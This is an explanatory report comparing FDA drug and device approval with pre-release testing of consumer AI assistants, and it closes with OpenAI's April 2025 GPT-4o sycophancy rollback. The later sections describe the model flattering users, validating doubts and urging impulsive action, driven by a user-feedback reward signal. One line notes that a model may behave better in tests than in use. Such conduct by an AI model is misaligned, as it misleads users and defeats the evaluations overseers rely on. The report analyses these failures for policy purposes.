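# Minimum testing before the release of consumer AI models, compared with drug and medical device regulation

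## How drugs, medical devices and AI assistants reach the public

A minimum testing rule bars a company from selling or releasing a product until it has gone through certain tests. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces such rules for drugs and many medical devices. Hundreds of millions of people use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, but the companies that build them mostly decide for themselves what to test before a release and for how long.

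People who want to change this often point to the FDA. In 2023, for example, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an FDA-like regime that would weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale AI deployment. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) quote that request in *An FDA for AI?*, complain that the analogy has mostly relied on vague metaphor, and define what the FDA does. They call it approval regulation, in which the regulator makes a firm run tests before it may take some further step, usually release, and then uses the results to allow or refuse that step. A law that requires tests but lets the company decide whether to release doesn't qualify, and neither does a licence that the regulator grants without looking at test data.

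### Drugs

Developers test a new drug first in the laboratory and then in animals. The FDA's *Drug Approval*, a teaching case study, puts this nonclinical work at three to six years, the trials in people at six to seven years, and the agency's review at six to twelve months. The total is nine and a half to fourteen years, or somewhat less when animal studies overlap with the trials.

Before anyone swallows the first dose, the company needs permission to test on people. It files an investigational new drug application with its animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, the written plan for each trial and whatever earlier human use has taught. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, reviewers have 30 days to go through the file. They then let the trials begin or impose a "clinical hold", which is rare. The guide gives these typical figures for what follows:

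| Phase | Participants | Length | What researchers want to learn | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | What dose the body tolerates, acute side effects | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More on safety, early signs of effect | About 33% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug works, less common side effects | About 25–30% |
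| IV | Several thousand patients | After approval | Safety in wider use | Not applicable |

Together, the pass rates imply that only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase I pass phase III. About 30 drop out in the first phase, 47 in the second and 16 or 17 in the third. Some are dropped for commercial reasons, but most of the failures come after a small, short trial has found nothing bad enough to stop the drug.

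The company then files its marketing application, called a new drug application, which must include the proposed label and reports on all studies, favourable or not. If the application is complete, the FDA has six to ten months to decide, according to its *Step 4*. A medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal data, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld results. A senior official makes the decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, the FDA considers the drug's safety and effectiveness in the proposed use, the wording of the label, and whether the factory can make the drug to a consistent standard. The FDA therefore approves a drug for a particular use. It can also ask for more studies before deciding, or require further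 ones once the drug is on sale. Drugs for some serious diseases can receive accelerated approval, a faster route based on an early measurement such as tumour shrinkage.

The FDA can change how much evidence it requires to approve a drug. In its guide to clinical research, the agency asks for adequate data from two large controlled trials. In February 2026, two of its top officials announced in a medical journal that one trial would normally be enough (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Former officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

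### Medical devices

Medical devices range from elastic bandages to implanted defibrillators, so the law sorts them by risk. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes class I devices as having minimal potential for harm, and its *Step 1* lists oxygen masks and surgical tools as examples. Makers of class I devices must register, keep records, follow good manufacturing practice and report adverse events (harms that occur in use, whatever their cause), but most of these devices need no review before sale. Class II devices carry moderate risk and may face extra requirements for their type, such as a performance standard or a patient registry. Class III devices sustain life, are implanted in the body or could cause serious injury.

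Of the three main routes through FDA review for medical devices, premarket approval, which applies to class III devices, most resembles the process for drugs. The maker must supply scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. The device version of the FDA's *Step 3* adds that data about one device cannot support the application for another.

Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute, the maker must show that a new device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. According to the Institute of Medicine's *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011), the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics or, if these differ, the maker must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety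 and efficacy. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, and so on back to products that were on sale in 1976. The Institute objected that nobody may ever have assessed the original device in this chain.

If a new kind of device has low to moderate risk and no predicate, its maker can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a classification for it. The maker has to show that general controls, with special controls if needed, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Once the FDA grants the request, later products can use the device as their predicate.

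Most medical devices never undergo a full clinical trial. Of some 50,000 devices that makers listed with the FDA between 2002 and 2007, the Institute of Medicine reports, 67% were exempt from premarket review, 31% came through 510(k) and 1% through premarket approval. And the FDA's *Investigational Device Exemption (IDE)* states that only a small percentage of 510(k) submissions need clinical data at all. (These are counts of products, so a tongue depressor weighs as much as a pacemaker.)

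Most AI-enabled medical devices have also reached the US market through 510(k), and few have reported a randomised trial. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 668 of 691 devices had come through 510(k) and six had reported a randomised trial. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials behind every AI device authorised up to December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and three to a trial whose main measure was something patients would care about, such as death or serious illness. They probably missed some trials, because they relied on links in the FDA's summaries, and devices with no registered trial have often passed bench tests. "Test it like a medical device" can mean anything from filling in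 a registration to running a trial for years, so a proposal that uses the phrase should specify the testing it would require.

### AI assistants

An AI assistant consists of a model and the other components its developer adds to it. The developer first pretrains a neural network to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing and code. Pretraining takes weeks or months and a great deal of computing power, and the resulting model can continue a document but is poor at conversation. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on example answers, on judgements by people or other models about which of two answers is better, and on tasks that a program can mark. Much of an assistant's manner comes from this stage, including how warm it sounds, what it refuses, and how readily it contradicts a user who is wrong.

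The remaining parts involve no training. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Memory is a store of notes or past conversations that the software gives the model when the same user returns. Filters are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, and block some of them or pass them to a different model. The interface determines, for example, whether the assistant can search the web or send an email.

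Before a release, developers run offline evaluations, in which they give the new version fixed sets of prompts and score its answers. Many also run A/B tests, in which a random sample of users gets the new version, everyone else stays on the old one, and the company compares the two groups on measures such as approval ratings and how often people return. If the results are good, the developer widens the release, all at once or in stages, and it can restore the old version if something goes wrong. An A/B test is an experiment on people, but a developer ordinarily doesn't need anyone's permission to run one, unlike a drug company, which needs the FDA's permission before testing a drug on people. Users in an A/B test may not know they are part of it.

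By custom, developers usually give a model a new name after a new pretraining run, but they can change everything else under the old name. A developer can post-train the same base model again and swap it in overnight, rewrite one line of the system prompt for every conversation that starts afterwards, loosen a filter, or alter what the memory keeps. Any of these can produce a behaviour change, meaning a change in how a deployed assistant answers or acts, and users often learn of it only by noticing. Memory can also change behaviour without a release, because it builds up as a person talks. Two people using the same version on the same day can therefore get quite different treatment.

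The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for an advisory committee, notes that a device may depend on a general model that is not itself a device and whose developer intends to change it rapidly. The agency partly addresses this problem for device makers through predetermined change control plans, which authorise specified changes in advance. General-purpose assistants are not authorised in the first place. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) attributes the agency's power to its control over which drugs can be sold, and found no equivalent control over AI companies' access to the market.

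### Intended use, and why most chatbots are not devices

US law treats software as a medical device when the company responsible for its label intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. Under the federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses*, published in the eCFR, the company's statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution may show this "objective intent".

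The same chatbot can be a wellness product or a medical device, depending on what its maker claims it does. If the company promises that it will help people relax and manage stress, that is a wellness claim, which Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists among the examples in the FDA's January 2026 policy on low-risk wellness products. If the company promises that it will treat depression, it is selling a medical device. A general-purpose assistant stays outside medical device regulation even more easily, because its maker offers it for tasks like drafting letters and fixing spreadsheets and makes no health claims, even if many users talk to it about personal problems such as a divorce.

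The FDA does not enforce its rules on some software that meets the definition of a device. One example in its briefing is an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day". The app is probably a device, but its risk is so low that the agency does not intend to regulate it. According to the same briefing, there are more than 1,200 authorised AI devices, none of them for mental health. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

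Some lawyers and researchers think AI companies are regulated too lightly. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) argues that chatbots regularly work as mental health tools whatever their label, and that many developers choose words like "wellness" and "companionship" to avoid device status. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to help users understand test results and prepare for appointments, drawing on their uploaded health records. Its marketing says it is not a diagnostic tool, but Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that such a disclaimer doesn't settle whether it is a medical device. The FDA's intended use regulation gives this view some support. Sidley's *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations Affect Drug and Medical Device Companies* (2021) lists a maker's knowledge of how people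 use its product among the possible evidence of intent. A developer that studies its users' conversations would have such knowledge. Sidley, a law firm, objects that the standard has become so broad that it may be no standard.

Reason magazine's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* argues that wellness chatbots should be spared the cost of device rules, which starts with a registration fee of $11,423 a year. It would keep those rules for apps such as Rejoyn and DaylightRx, whose makers sell them as treatments. The article also praises a chatbot called Therabot for cutting depressive symptoms by 51%. A company that advertised that figure would be close to making a treatment claim. The intended-use test therefore gives companies an incentive to say less about what their products do for people's health, because they then have less to prove.

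In August 2026, the FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* floated an approach modelled loosely on how physicians qualify, with benchmark tests first and clinical confirmation after. The paper concerns devices and proposes no change of policy. A testing rule meant to cover general-purpose assistants would need a trigger other than medical device status, such as the number of users.

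### Waiting and proving

Premarket review means that a regulator or another outside body examines a product before its maker may sell or release it. The maker can run the tests itself, as drug makers do. A rule can also require gating evidence, which is test results that must be in hand before release, or a minimum testing period, which is a fixed time that testing must last whatever the results. Proposals for AI tend to treat these two requirements as one.

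A law could require a minimum testing period or a minimum standard of evidence, and a developer can meet either without meeting the other. Suppose a developer has post-trained its assistant to be warmer, which might make it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users or flatter them when it should not. If the law requires only 14 days of testing, the developer could give the new version to 1,000 volunteers, find that it endorses their mistakes 12% of the time, against 8% for the current version, and still release it on day 15. If the law instead requires the developer to show, on 5,000 scripted conversations, that the new version endorses mistakes no more often than the current one, the developer could run them overnight, get 7% against 8%, and release it the next morning. It would have learnt nothing about people who talk to the assistant every day for a fortnight.

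US drug law requires evidence before a drug can be sold but sets no general minimum length for a trial. Under the FDA's guide to clinical research, the researchers who design a trial decide its length, within federal standards. The closest thing to a fixed wait is the 30-day period before human testing, when the FDA reviews the application. Phase III takes one to four years, mainly because of the time needed to enrol patients and observe their outcomes. In its briefing on mental health devices, the agency likewise bases the length of a study on the course of the disorder and the expected length of treatment.

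## Where the comparison with medicine holds and where it fails

Approval regulation combines compulsory tests with a regulator's power to veto release, and Carpenter and Ezell argue that each strengthens the other. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers of the largest models to report certain test results to the government but gave no official the power to stop a release because of them.

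### Why a veto makes companies test more

A company that only has to run tests can choose the cheapest ones that satisfy the wording of the law. If the regulator can refuse the release, the company needs results that will convince the regulator, which is probably harder to convince than the company's own managers. The company therefore runs more experiments and uses methods the regulator trusts. The regulator needs the results to decide, so it has a reason to check how the company got them and to write rules for proper testing. According to Carpenter and Ezell, most of the cost of approval regulation comes from these experiments and little from the agency's decision.

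The veto also affects how a company behaves between applications. Drug companies earn more from new drugs than from old ones, partly because patents expire, so even a rich company wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug. Developers of assistants would return to the regulator far more often, since they can change their products every few weeks. They have less to fear from fines, which the AI Now Institute describes as little more than a budget line for the largest technology firms.

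What companies do after approval suggests how much the FDA's veto matters. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of those commitments and submitted another eight studies for review. Some of the rest may have needed more time. But a company can't put off a trial this way when it needs the result to start selling.

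### Six conditions, applied to a consumer assistant

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that drug regulation relies on and ask whether frontier AI (the most capable models) meets them. They are mainly concerned with catastrophic risks, and they suspect that the conditions for an effective regime don't yet exist. A consumer assistant also poses everyday risks. It can use flattery to discourage a user from seeing a doctor, reinforce a delusion or confidently give the wrong dose of a medicine. For harms like these, the answer changes for several of the six conditions.

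| Condition | Drugs | Frontier models, catastrophic risk (Carpenter and Ezell) | Consumer assistants, everyday harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | Yes, a molecule | Doubtful, because many parties can modify a model | Doubtful, but developers could number their versions |
| Identifiable firms | Yes | Mostly, for now | Yes |
| Methods that measure known risks | Yes | No | For behaviour, yes; for its consequences, not yet |
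| Testing that outsiders can observe | Yes | No | No, but a law could change this cheaply |
| Development that outsiders can observe | Mostly | Partly, by tracking computing power | Launches yes, silent changes no |
| Supportive industry structure | Yes | Unclear | Few large firms, but no doctors or insurers |

A drug stays the same molecule from the trial to the pharmacy, so researchers can pool the experience of thousands of patients. A complaint about an AI assistant may concern a version that is no longer in use. But drugs are easy to identify partly because the law created categories such as "investigational new drug". A statute could likewise require developers to number every combination of model, instructions and filters, and record which one produced each answer. The assistant's memory would still vary from user to user, and legislators would have to decide which changes require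 a new test.

The firms are easier to identify, since nobody can serve an assistant to 100 million people anonymously. Carpenter and Ezell worry about small developers and open models that anyone can download and alter. A rule that applied only above a certain number of users would exempt most of those. It would still cover some companies that build an assistant on another firm's model and know too little about it to test it well, so the rule might have to require the supplier to help.

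Catastrophic harm differs from everyday harm most in how well it can be measured. Researchers who run drug trials know most of what can go wrong. For instance, they have established ways to detect liver damage and know roughly how often it leads to a transplant or death. Carpenter and Ezell find nothing comparable for AI catastrophes, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of most of them, and there may be some that nobody has thought of. They consider this perhaps the most important obstacle to an FDA for AI.

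An assistant's everyday failures are common enough to count. If a version endorses a user's mistake in one conversation in a hundred, 5,000 scripted conversations will contain about 50 cases, which a tester can compare with the current version's total. Testers don't yet have an agreed estimate of the resulting harm, such as how many people make a worse decision when an assistant endorses 12% of their mistakes instead of 8%. Scripted tests can also mislead if the questions have leaked into the training data or if the model behaves better in tests than in use.

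Outsiders usually know when a drug trial is under way, because the company has registered the drug with the FDA and the trial takes place in hospitals and clinics. An AI developer tests an assistant on its own computers, so it could run 20 evaluations and publish only the three that went well. Carpenter and Ezell call AI developers' documentation inconsistent and incomplete, and contrast these companies with banks, which answer to more than 60,000 government examiners. A law could require developers to register each test before running it. A regulator with early access to the model could also repeat the test, which is rarely practical in medicine.

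Secret development matters a great deal for catastrophic risk, because someone could steal a dangerous model before the public has heard of it. It matters less for everyday harms such as flattery, which begin only when people can use the assistant. For these harms, the regulator's problem is detecting secret changes to an assistant already in use. It could ask the product the same questions every day and compare the answers, but it would learn more if developers had to announce their changes.

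### What developers can do and drug companies cannot

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used in antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, recounts that the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the 633 crates. More than 100 people had died by the time they collected what was left. Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

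The developer of a faulty AI assistant can often restore the previous version remotely within a day. That weakens the case for long tests before release, provided somebody notices the fault. A rollback can't undo the effects of advice people have already followed, and it doesn't reach copies of an open model that people run on their own machines.

Developers can also log almost every use of their product, subject to privacy rules and what users have agreed to, whereas a drug company doesn't know which patients took their pill on a given day. Developers can assign users to versions at random at almost no cost, so they can run comparisons far larger than any drug trial. Suppose an assistant has 100 million weekly users and its developer gives a new version to 1% of them for a week. If the new version harms one extra person in 10,000, that group of one million will contain about 100 extra cases.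 A side effect that rare would most likely not appear in a phase III trial of 3,000 patients.

However, the company might not see those 100 cases. A log can show that a user asked about stopping her medication and that the assistant praised the idea, but not whether she stopped. In medicine, regulators can search health records for patterns of harm after a drug goes on sale. Developers of assistants have excellent records of what users were told but know little about what happened to them afterwards, so a testing rule may have to make developers follow up some users through surveys or interviews. A trial on a million people also exposes all of them to the fault, which is a good reason to begin with fewer.

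### What medicine has and assistants lack

The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits for one stated use, but an AI assistant has many uses. The same version may help one person with a tax form and encourage another to cut off her family, and there is no obvious common unit for weighing that benefit against that harm. The AI Now Institute adds that the makers of general-purpose systems seldom make specific, testable claims about them.

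There is no agreed measure of benefit either. Drug makers agree with the FDA in advance on what a trial will measure. Developers of assistants can easily collect approval ratings and count return visits, but a sycophantic assistant may do well on both. AI Now wants regulators to examine the benefits of AI alongside its dangers, and warns against using profit or growth as the main measure.

A regulator could avoid the problem by asking only whether a new version is worse than the current one on a list of named harms. That would resemble the 510(k) route for medical devices more than drug approval. It would also share the weakness that the Institute of Medicine found in that route, since nobody may ever have assessed the first version in the chain of comparisons.

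No one prescribes an AI assistant. The FDA can approve a drug that is dangerous for some patients because doctors will keep it from them, and insurers can refuse to pay for one that doesn't help. AI Now calls these professions a second line of defence, important when the FDA's own review has fallen short. Over-the-counter drugs are a closer comparison, but they come with a fixed dose and a label that names the complaint they treat. An assistant may treat a person in a manic episode like everyone else. A good average test result is therefore less reassuring for an assistant than for a prescription drug, and testers need to include the people whom a doctor would have screened out.

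### Approving the product or the model

AI Now asked a group of doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and former officials whether the United States needs an FDA for AI. Many answered "No, at least not in that exact form." AI Now concludes that FDA-style review suits a finished application better than the general model underlying it, because nobody can list in advance everything people will do with the model. A consumer assistant falls between the two because it is a finished product with open-ended uses.

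AI Now emphasises that the buyer of an AI system may not be the person it affects, as when an employer buys a hiring system that rejects an applicant. This problem mostly doesn't arise with consumer assistants, because the person who chooses one is usually the person it affects. AI Now also values approval because it produces knowledge. Drug companies had little reason to study how their products worked until the government demanded evidence. If AI developers had to publish test results, everyone might similarly learn which training choices make an assistant more sycophantic.

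*Certified Safe* would require approval of the model itself. Its proposal is based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft types, and it covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. To get permission to begin training, the developer must submit the design, a timetable, predictions of the model's capabilities at various points, and plans for safety and security. The regulator compares the predictions with the results as training proceeds, and can pause the work if the model becomes much more capable than expected. Meanwhile, the developer and the regulator draw up a "certification basis", which lists every requirement the model must meet before release, and a plan for testing each one. The developer then runs the tests, and if the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for its deployment and later monitoring.

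This scheme deliberately leaves out the products built on a model, so it would miss many changes that matter to users of assistants, such as a rewritten system prompt. AI Now's focus on applications makes more sense for addressing everyday harm.

The certification basis would still be useful. *Certified Safe* proposes that each requirement be specific and testable, like the FAA's rule that the emergency lights in an aircraft cabin must last at least ten minutes after a landing. One requirement for an assistant might be that it endorses no more than 8% of the mistakes in 5,000 conversations that the developer hasn't seen. *Certified Safe* also warns that a list of narrow requirements can give an illusion of safety. For example, an assistant could pass this test and still praise ruinous business plans.

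### Objections to the analogy

Minimum testing could delay the release of new models. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro points out that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while developers produce new models in months. But aircraft makers have to build and fly prototypes, whereas a developer can run many tests of an assistant overnight. To save time, *Certified Safe* proposes planning the tests while the model trains. A minor update doesn't leave that time for planning, so even a short review could delay it. How much the delay matters depends on the update.

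Castro also argues that American rules would burden American companies while determined bad actors got similar models from abroad. This is a serious problem for a rule against misuse, which can fail if one attacker finds another supplier. A rule against sycophancy protects people who aren't trying to get around it, so it does some good even if a few of them switch to a foreign product. The government could also apply it to every company that serves American consumers, much as the FDA can turn away imported drugs. Strict countries don't always lose out, either. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe long had laxer drug standards than the United States and eventually moved toward the American ones.

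Helen Toner of Georgetown University, in remarks carried by Encode, objects that many of the most worrying risks come from how AI companies use their models internally. She argues that a barrier to release does nothing about those risks and delays independent experts' access to the model. The point about internal use concerns frontier risk and does not weaken the case for protecting consumers. The point about delayed access also applies to assistants, but a rule could address it by giving outside testers access before release.

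The danger of political abuse is harder to dismiss. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, fears that an AI regulator would fall under industry's influence or punish companies that the government dislikes. The FDA's record gives some grounds for the first fear. AI Now cites an estimate that fees from applicants pay for 65% of the agency's work, and notes that one commissioner joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation. Londoño partly answers the second fear by comparing the FDA's process with the White House's informal vetting of frontier models in 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw its Claude Fable model for weeks, and finding the informal version worse in some respects. An agency acting under a statute has to give technical reasons, publish them and allow appeals. This is a reason to write the rule in detail, though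 a regulator that deals with a company every few weeks will still have many chances to treat it unfairly.

### The free-speech objection

Unlike drugs, assistants produce words, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution generally forbids "prior restraint", which means requiring people to get the government's permission before they express something. Castro compares AI models to publishing and points out that American law normally deals with fraud or defamation after publication. On this view, requiring approval for assistants looks like requiring a licence to publish.

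Courts haven't decided whether an assistant's answers count as speech. The first to face the question heard a suit against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that the judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. She did not decide at that stage whether the chatbot's output was speech, but according to *The Listener's First Amendment* she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The case then settled. FIRE, a free-speech group, argued in a brief that the ruling broke with a tradition of protecting new media. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) responds to the tragedy by noting that the Supreme Court has repeatedly dealt with disturbing speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't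 Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers a similar argument over a shooting at Florida State University. Both suits seek to hold a company liable after the event, so even a clear ruling might be of little help in judging a rule that delays a release.

First Amendment protection would not rule out all regulation. Lyons concludes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) that many chatbot outputs are protected speech. He adds in a sequel, *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (2026), that the outcome depends on a rule's purpose and its effect on speech. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026) that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive, but that it would be wrong to treat everything or nothing as speech. Thayer sees a strong constitutional basis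 for age checks, parental controls and transparency requirements in *AFPI Releases New Report on AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026).

Some forms of testing rule are therefore safer than others. A duty to run tests and publish the results is probably the easiest to defend. AI Now describes a Supreme Court precedent, *Zauderer*, under which courts are more lenient toward laws requiring companies to disclose factual and uncontroversial information, though it was unclear in 2024 whether they would apply it to online platforms. Requiring models to reach a pass mark is riskier. The Cato Institute worries that even voluntary standards push developers to narrow the range of lawful speech, and recommends that standards ignore content except for a short list of catastrophic harms. A limit on sycophancy could hardly ignore content, because a tester has to read what the assistant said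 to decide whether it was sycophantic. A rule against giving wrong doses of medicine would be safer than one against excessive praise for a user's politics.

The veto is the part most vulnerable to legal challenge, but it also gives companies their reason to test thoroughly. A legislature that dropped it to satisfy the courts would lose much of what makes drug regulation work. It might do better to set the passing standard in advance and let every assistant that meets it be released, which would leave officials little room to favour or punish a point of view.

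## How developers test assistants before release, and what they missed in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users too much. The company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how OpenAI tests an update between training and release, and why nobody stopped this one.

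### The steps before a release

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For a typical update, its researchers test many small changes to the training process separately and combine them in a single model, which then goes through several kinds of checks.

Offline evaluations cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI uses the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. Staff experts also spend a lot of time talking to the model, which they call "vibe checks". They look for faults that automated tests miss and judge whether the model follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should act.

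The safety evaluations deal mostly with malicious users, though they also cover the model's answers about suicide and health. If a model may be among the most capable in existence, OpenAI checks whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. People inside and outside the company also try to make such models misbehave, which is called red teaming. Finally, the company runs an A/B test on a small number of users. For big launches, it publishes a system card, a report on the safety tests and their results.

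| Step | What OpenAI wants to know | Role in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Is the model good at its tasks? | Informed the decision |
| Vibe checks | Does it feel right in conversation? | Informed the decision |
| Safety evaluations | Will it help a malicious user do harm? | Could block the launch |
| Tests for hallucination and deception | Does it invent facts or mislead people? | Mostly tracked progress |
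| Frontier risk tests and red teaming | Could it help cause a catastrophe, and can attackers break its defences? | Part of the safety review, for the most capable or riskiest releases |
| A/B test | Do users like it? | Informed the decision |

A safety failure could therefore stop a launch, but managers used their judgment about problems with the assistant's manner. The post-mortem doesn't give the A/B test's size or length.

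### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's written rules for stopping a release, set out in its *Preparedness Framework*, concern catastrophic risks. Under the April 2025 version, the company won't deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. The leaders can block a release, but they also have a commercial interest in selling the model.

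Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained in Fortune (2025) that the revised framework also dropped the requirement to safety-test fine-tuned models, meaning existing models that have had some further training. He was otherwise happy with the update. Nine days after that article, OpenAI finished rolling out the flattering version of GPT-4o, which had been made by further training. Even if the requirement had remained, a test for catastrophic capabilities would probably have missed the flattery.

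The company's newer rules have the same limit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, covers severe harms, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. It sorts them into four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further safeguards. For manipulation, however, by which it mainly means propaganda and election interference, the company calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. None of the four categories fits well when an assistant tells a user that his plan to stop his medication is brave.

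Anthropic and Google have also published policies for their most capable models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compares such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It finds commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready, and timetables for evaluations during training, before deployment and afterwards. According to GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, developers across the industry use evaluations before deployment to help decide under what conditions to release a model and how to design its safeguards.

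Developers often respond to a worrying test result by restricting the release. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer their most cyber-capable configurations only to vetted users. This works for a skill few customers need, but it would make little sense for sycophancy, because the general public is the group that needs protection from it.

### The GPT-4o update

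The April update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined.

In the best-documented change, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

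An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 30% of the total, the candid answer scores higher overall, at 0.64 to 0.55. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.65 to 0.60. Once the weight on the thumbs signal passes about 43%, training favours the flattering answer, even though the developer hasn't told the model to flatter anyone and the primary signal still scores the candid answer higher.

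Before the launch, the offline evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for a while, but the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made their work part of the launch process. Managers had to weigh the good test results against a few experts' concerns, and they decided to launch.

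| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | It completes the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, staff conclude that the model is misbehaving; late that night they change the system prompt to reduce the damage |
| Monday 28 April | They start a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes the post-mortem |

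OpenAI recognised the fault about three days after the rollout began, softened it a few hours later and removed it about five days after the rollout began. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week. If all of them had the new version for four days, that would be about 290 million user-weeks (a user-week is one person using a product for one week). The true figure must be lower, because some people used other models.

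OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company hadn't announced the update because it expected people to find it subtle, so users whose assistant suddenly praised everything they wrote hadn't been told that anything had changed.

### Why the good results misled OpenAI

OpenAI relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to test it, so the test was likely to favour any flattery the training had encouraged.

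A bigger A/B test wouldn't have shown whether users preferred the new version because it was more helpful or because it agreed with them. Suppose users approve of 80% of the old version's answers and 82% of the new version's. With 10,000 ratings for each version, the gap is about 3.6 times the difference that chance would typically produce, so the company can be fairly sure that it is real. With 100,000 ratings for each, it is about 11 times that difference. The extra ratings make the company more certain that users prefer the new version, but they don't show why.

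A longer test might have caught the problem. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. People may enjoy praise at first and tire of it within weeks. They may also come to depend on it, in which case a longer test that measured only approval and return visits would have made the update look even better.

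OpenAI tested the changes together before the launch, but this wasn't enough because the tests didn't measure what had gone wrong.

The programmer Simon Willison drew a different lesson in a post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025). He thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI agrees that it should have listened to its testers. But a feeling that a model is "slightly off" is a weak reason to cancel a release, and OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't include how often testers have felt the same about updates that turned out fine. If they complain about every second update, always obeying them would stop many harmless ones. It would have been more useful to treat their unease as a reason to test further, for instance by giving the model a few hundred bad ideas and counting how many it praised.

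### The promise to block launches

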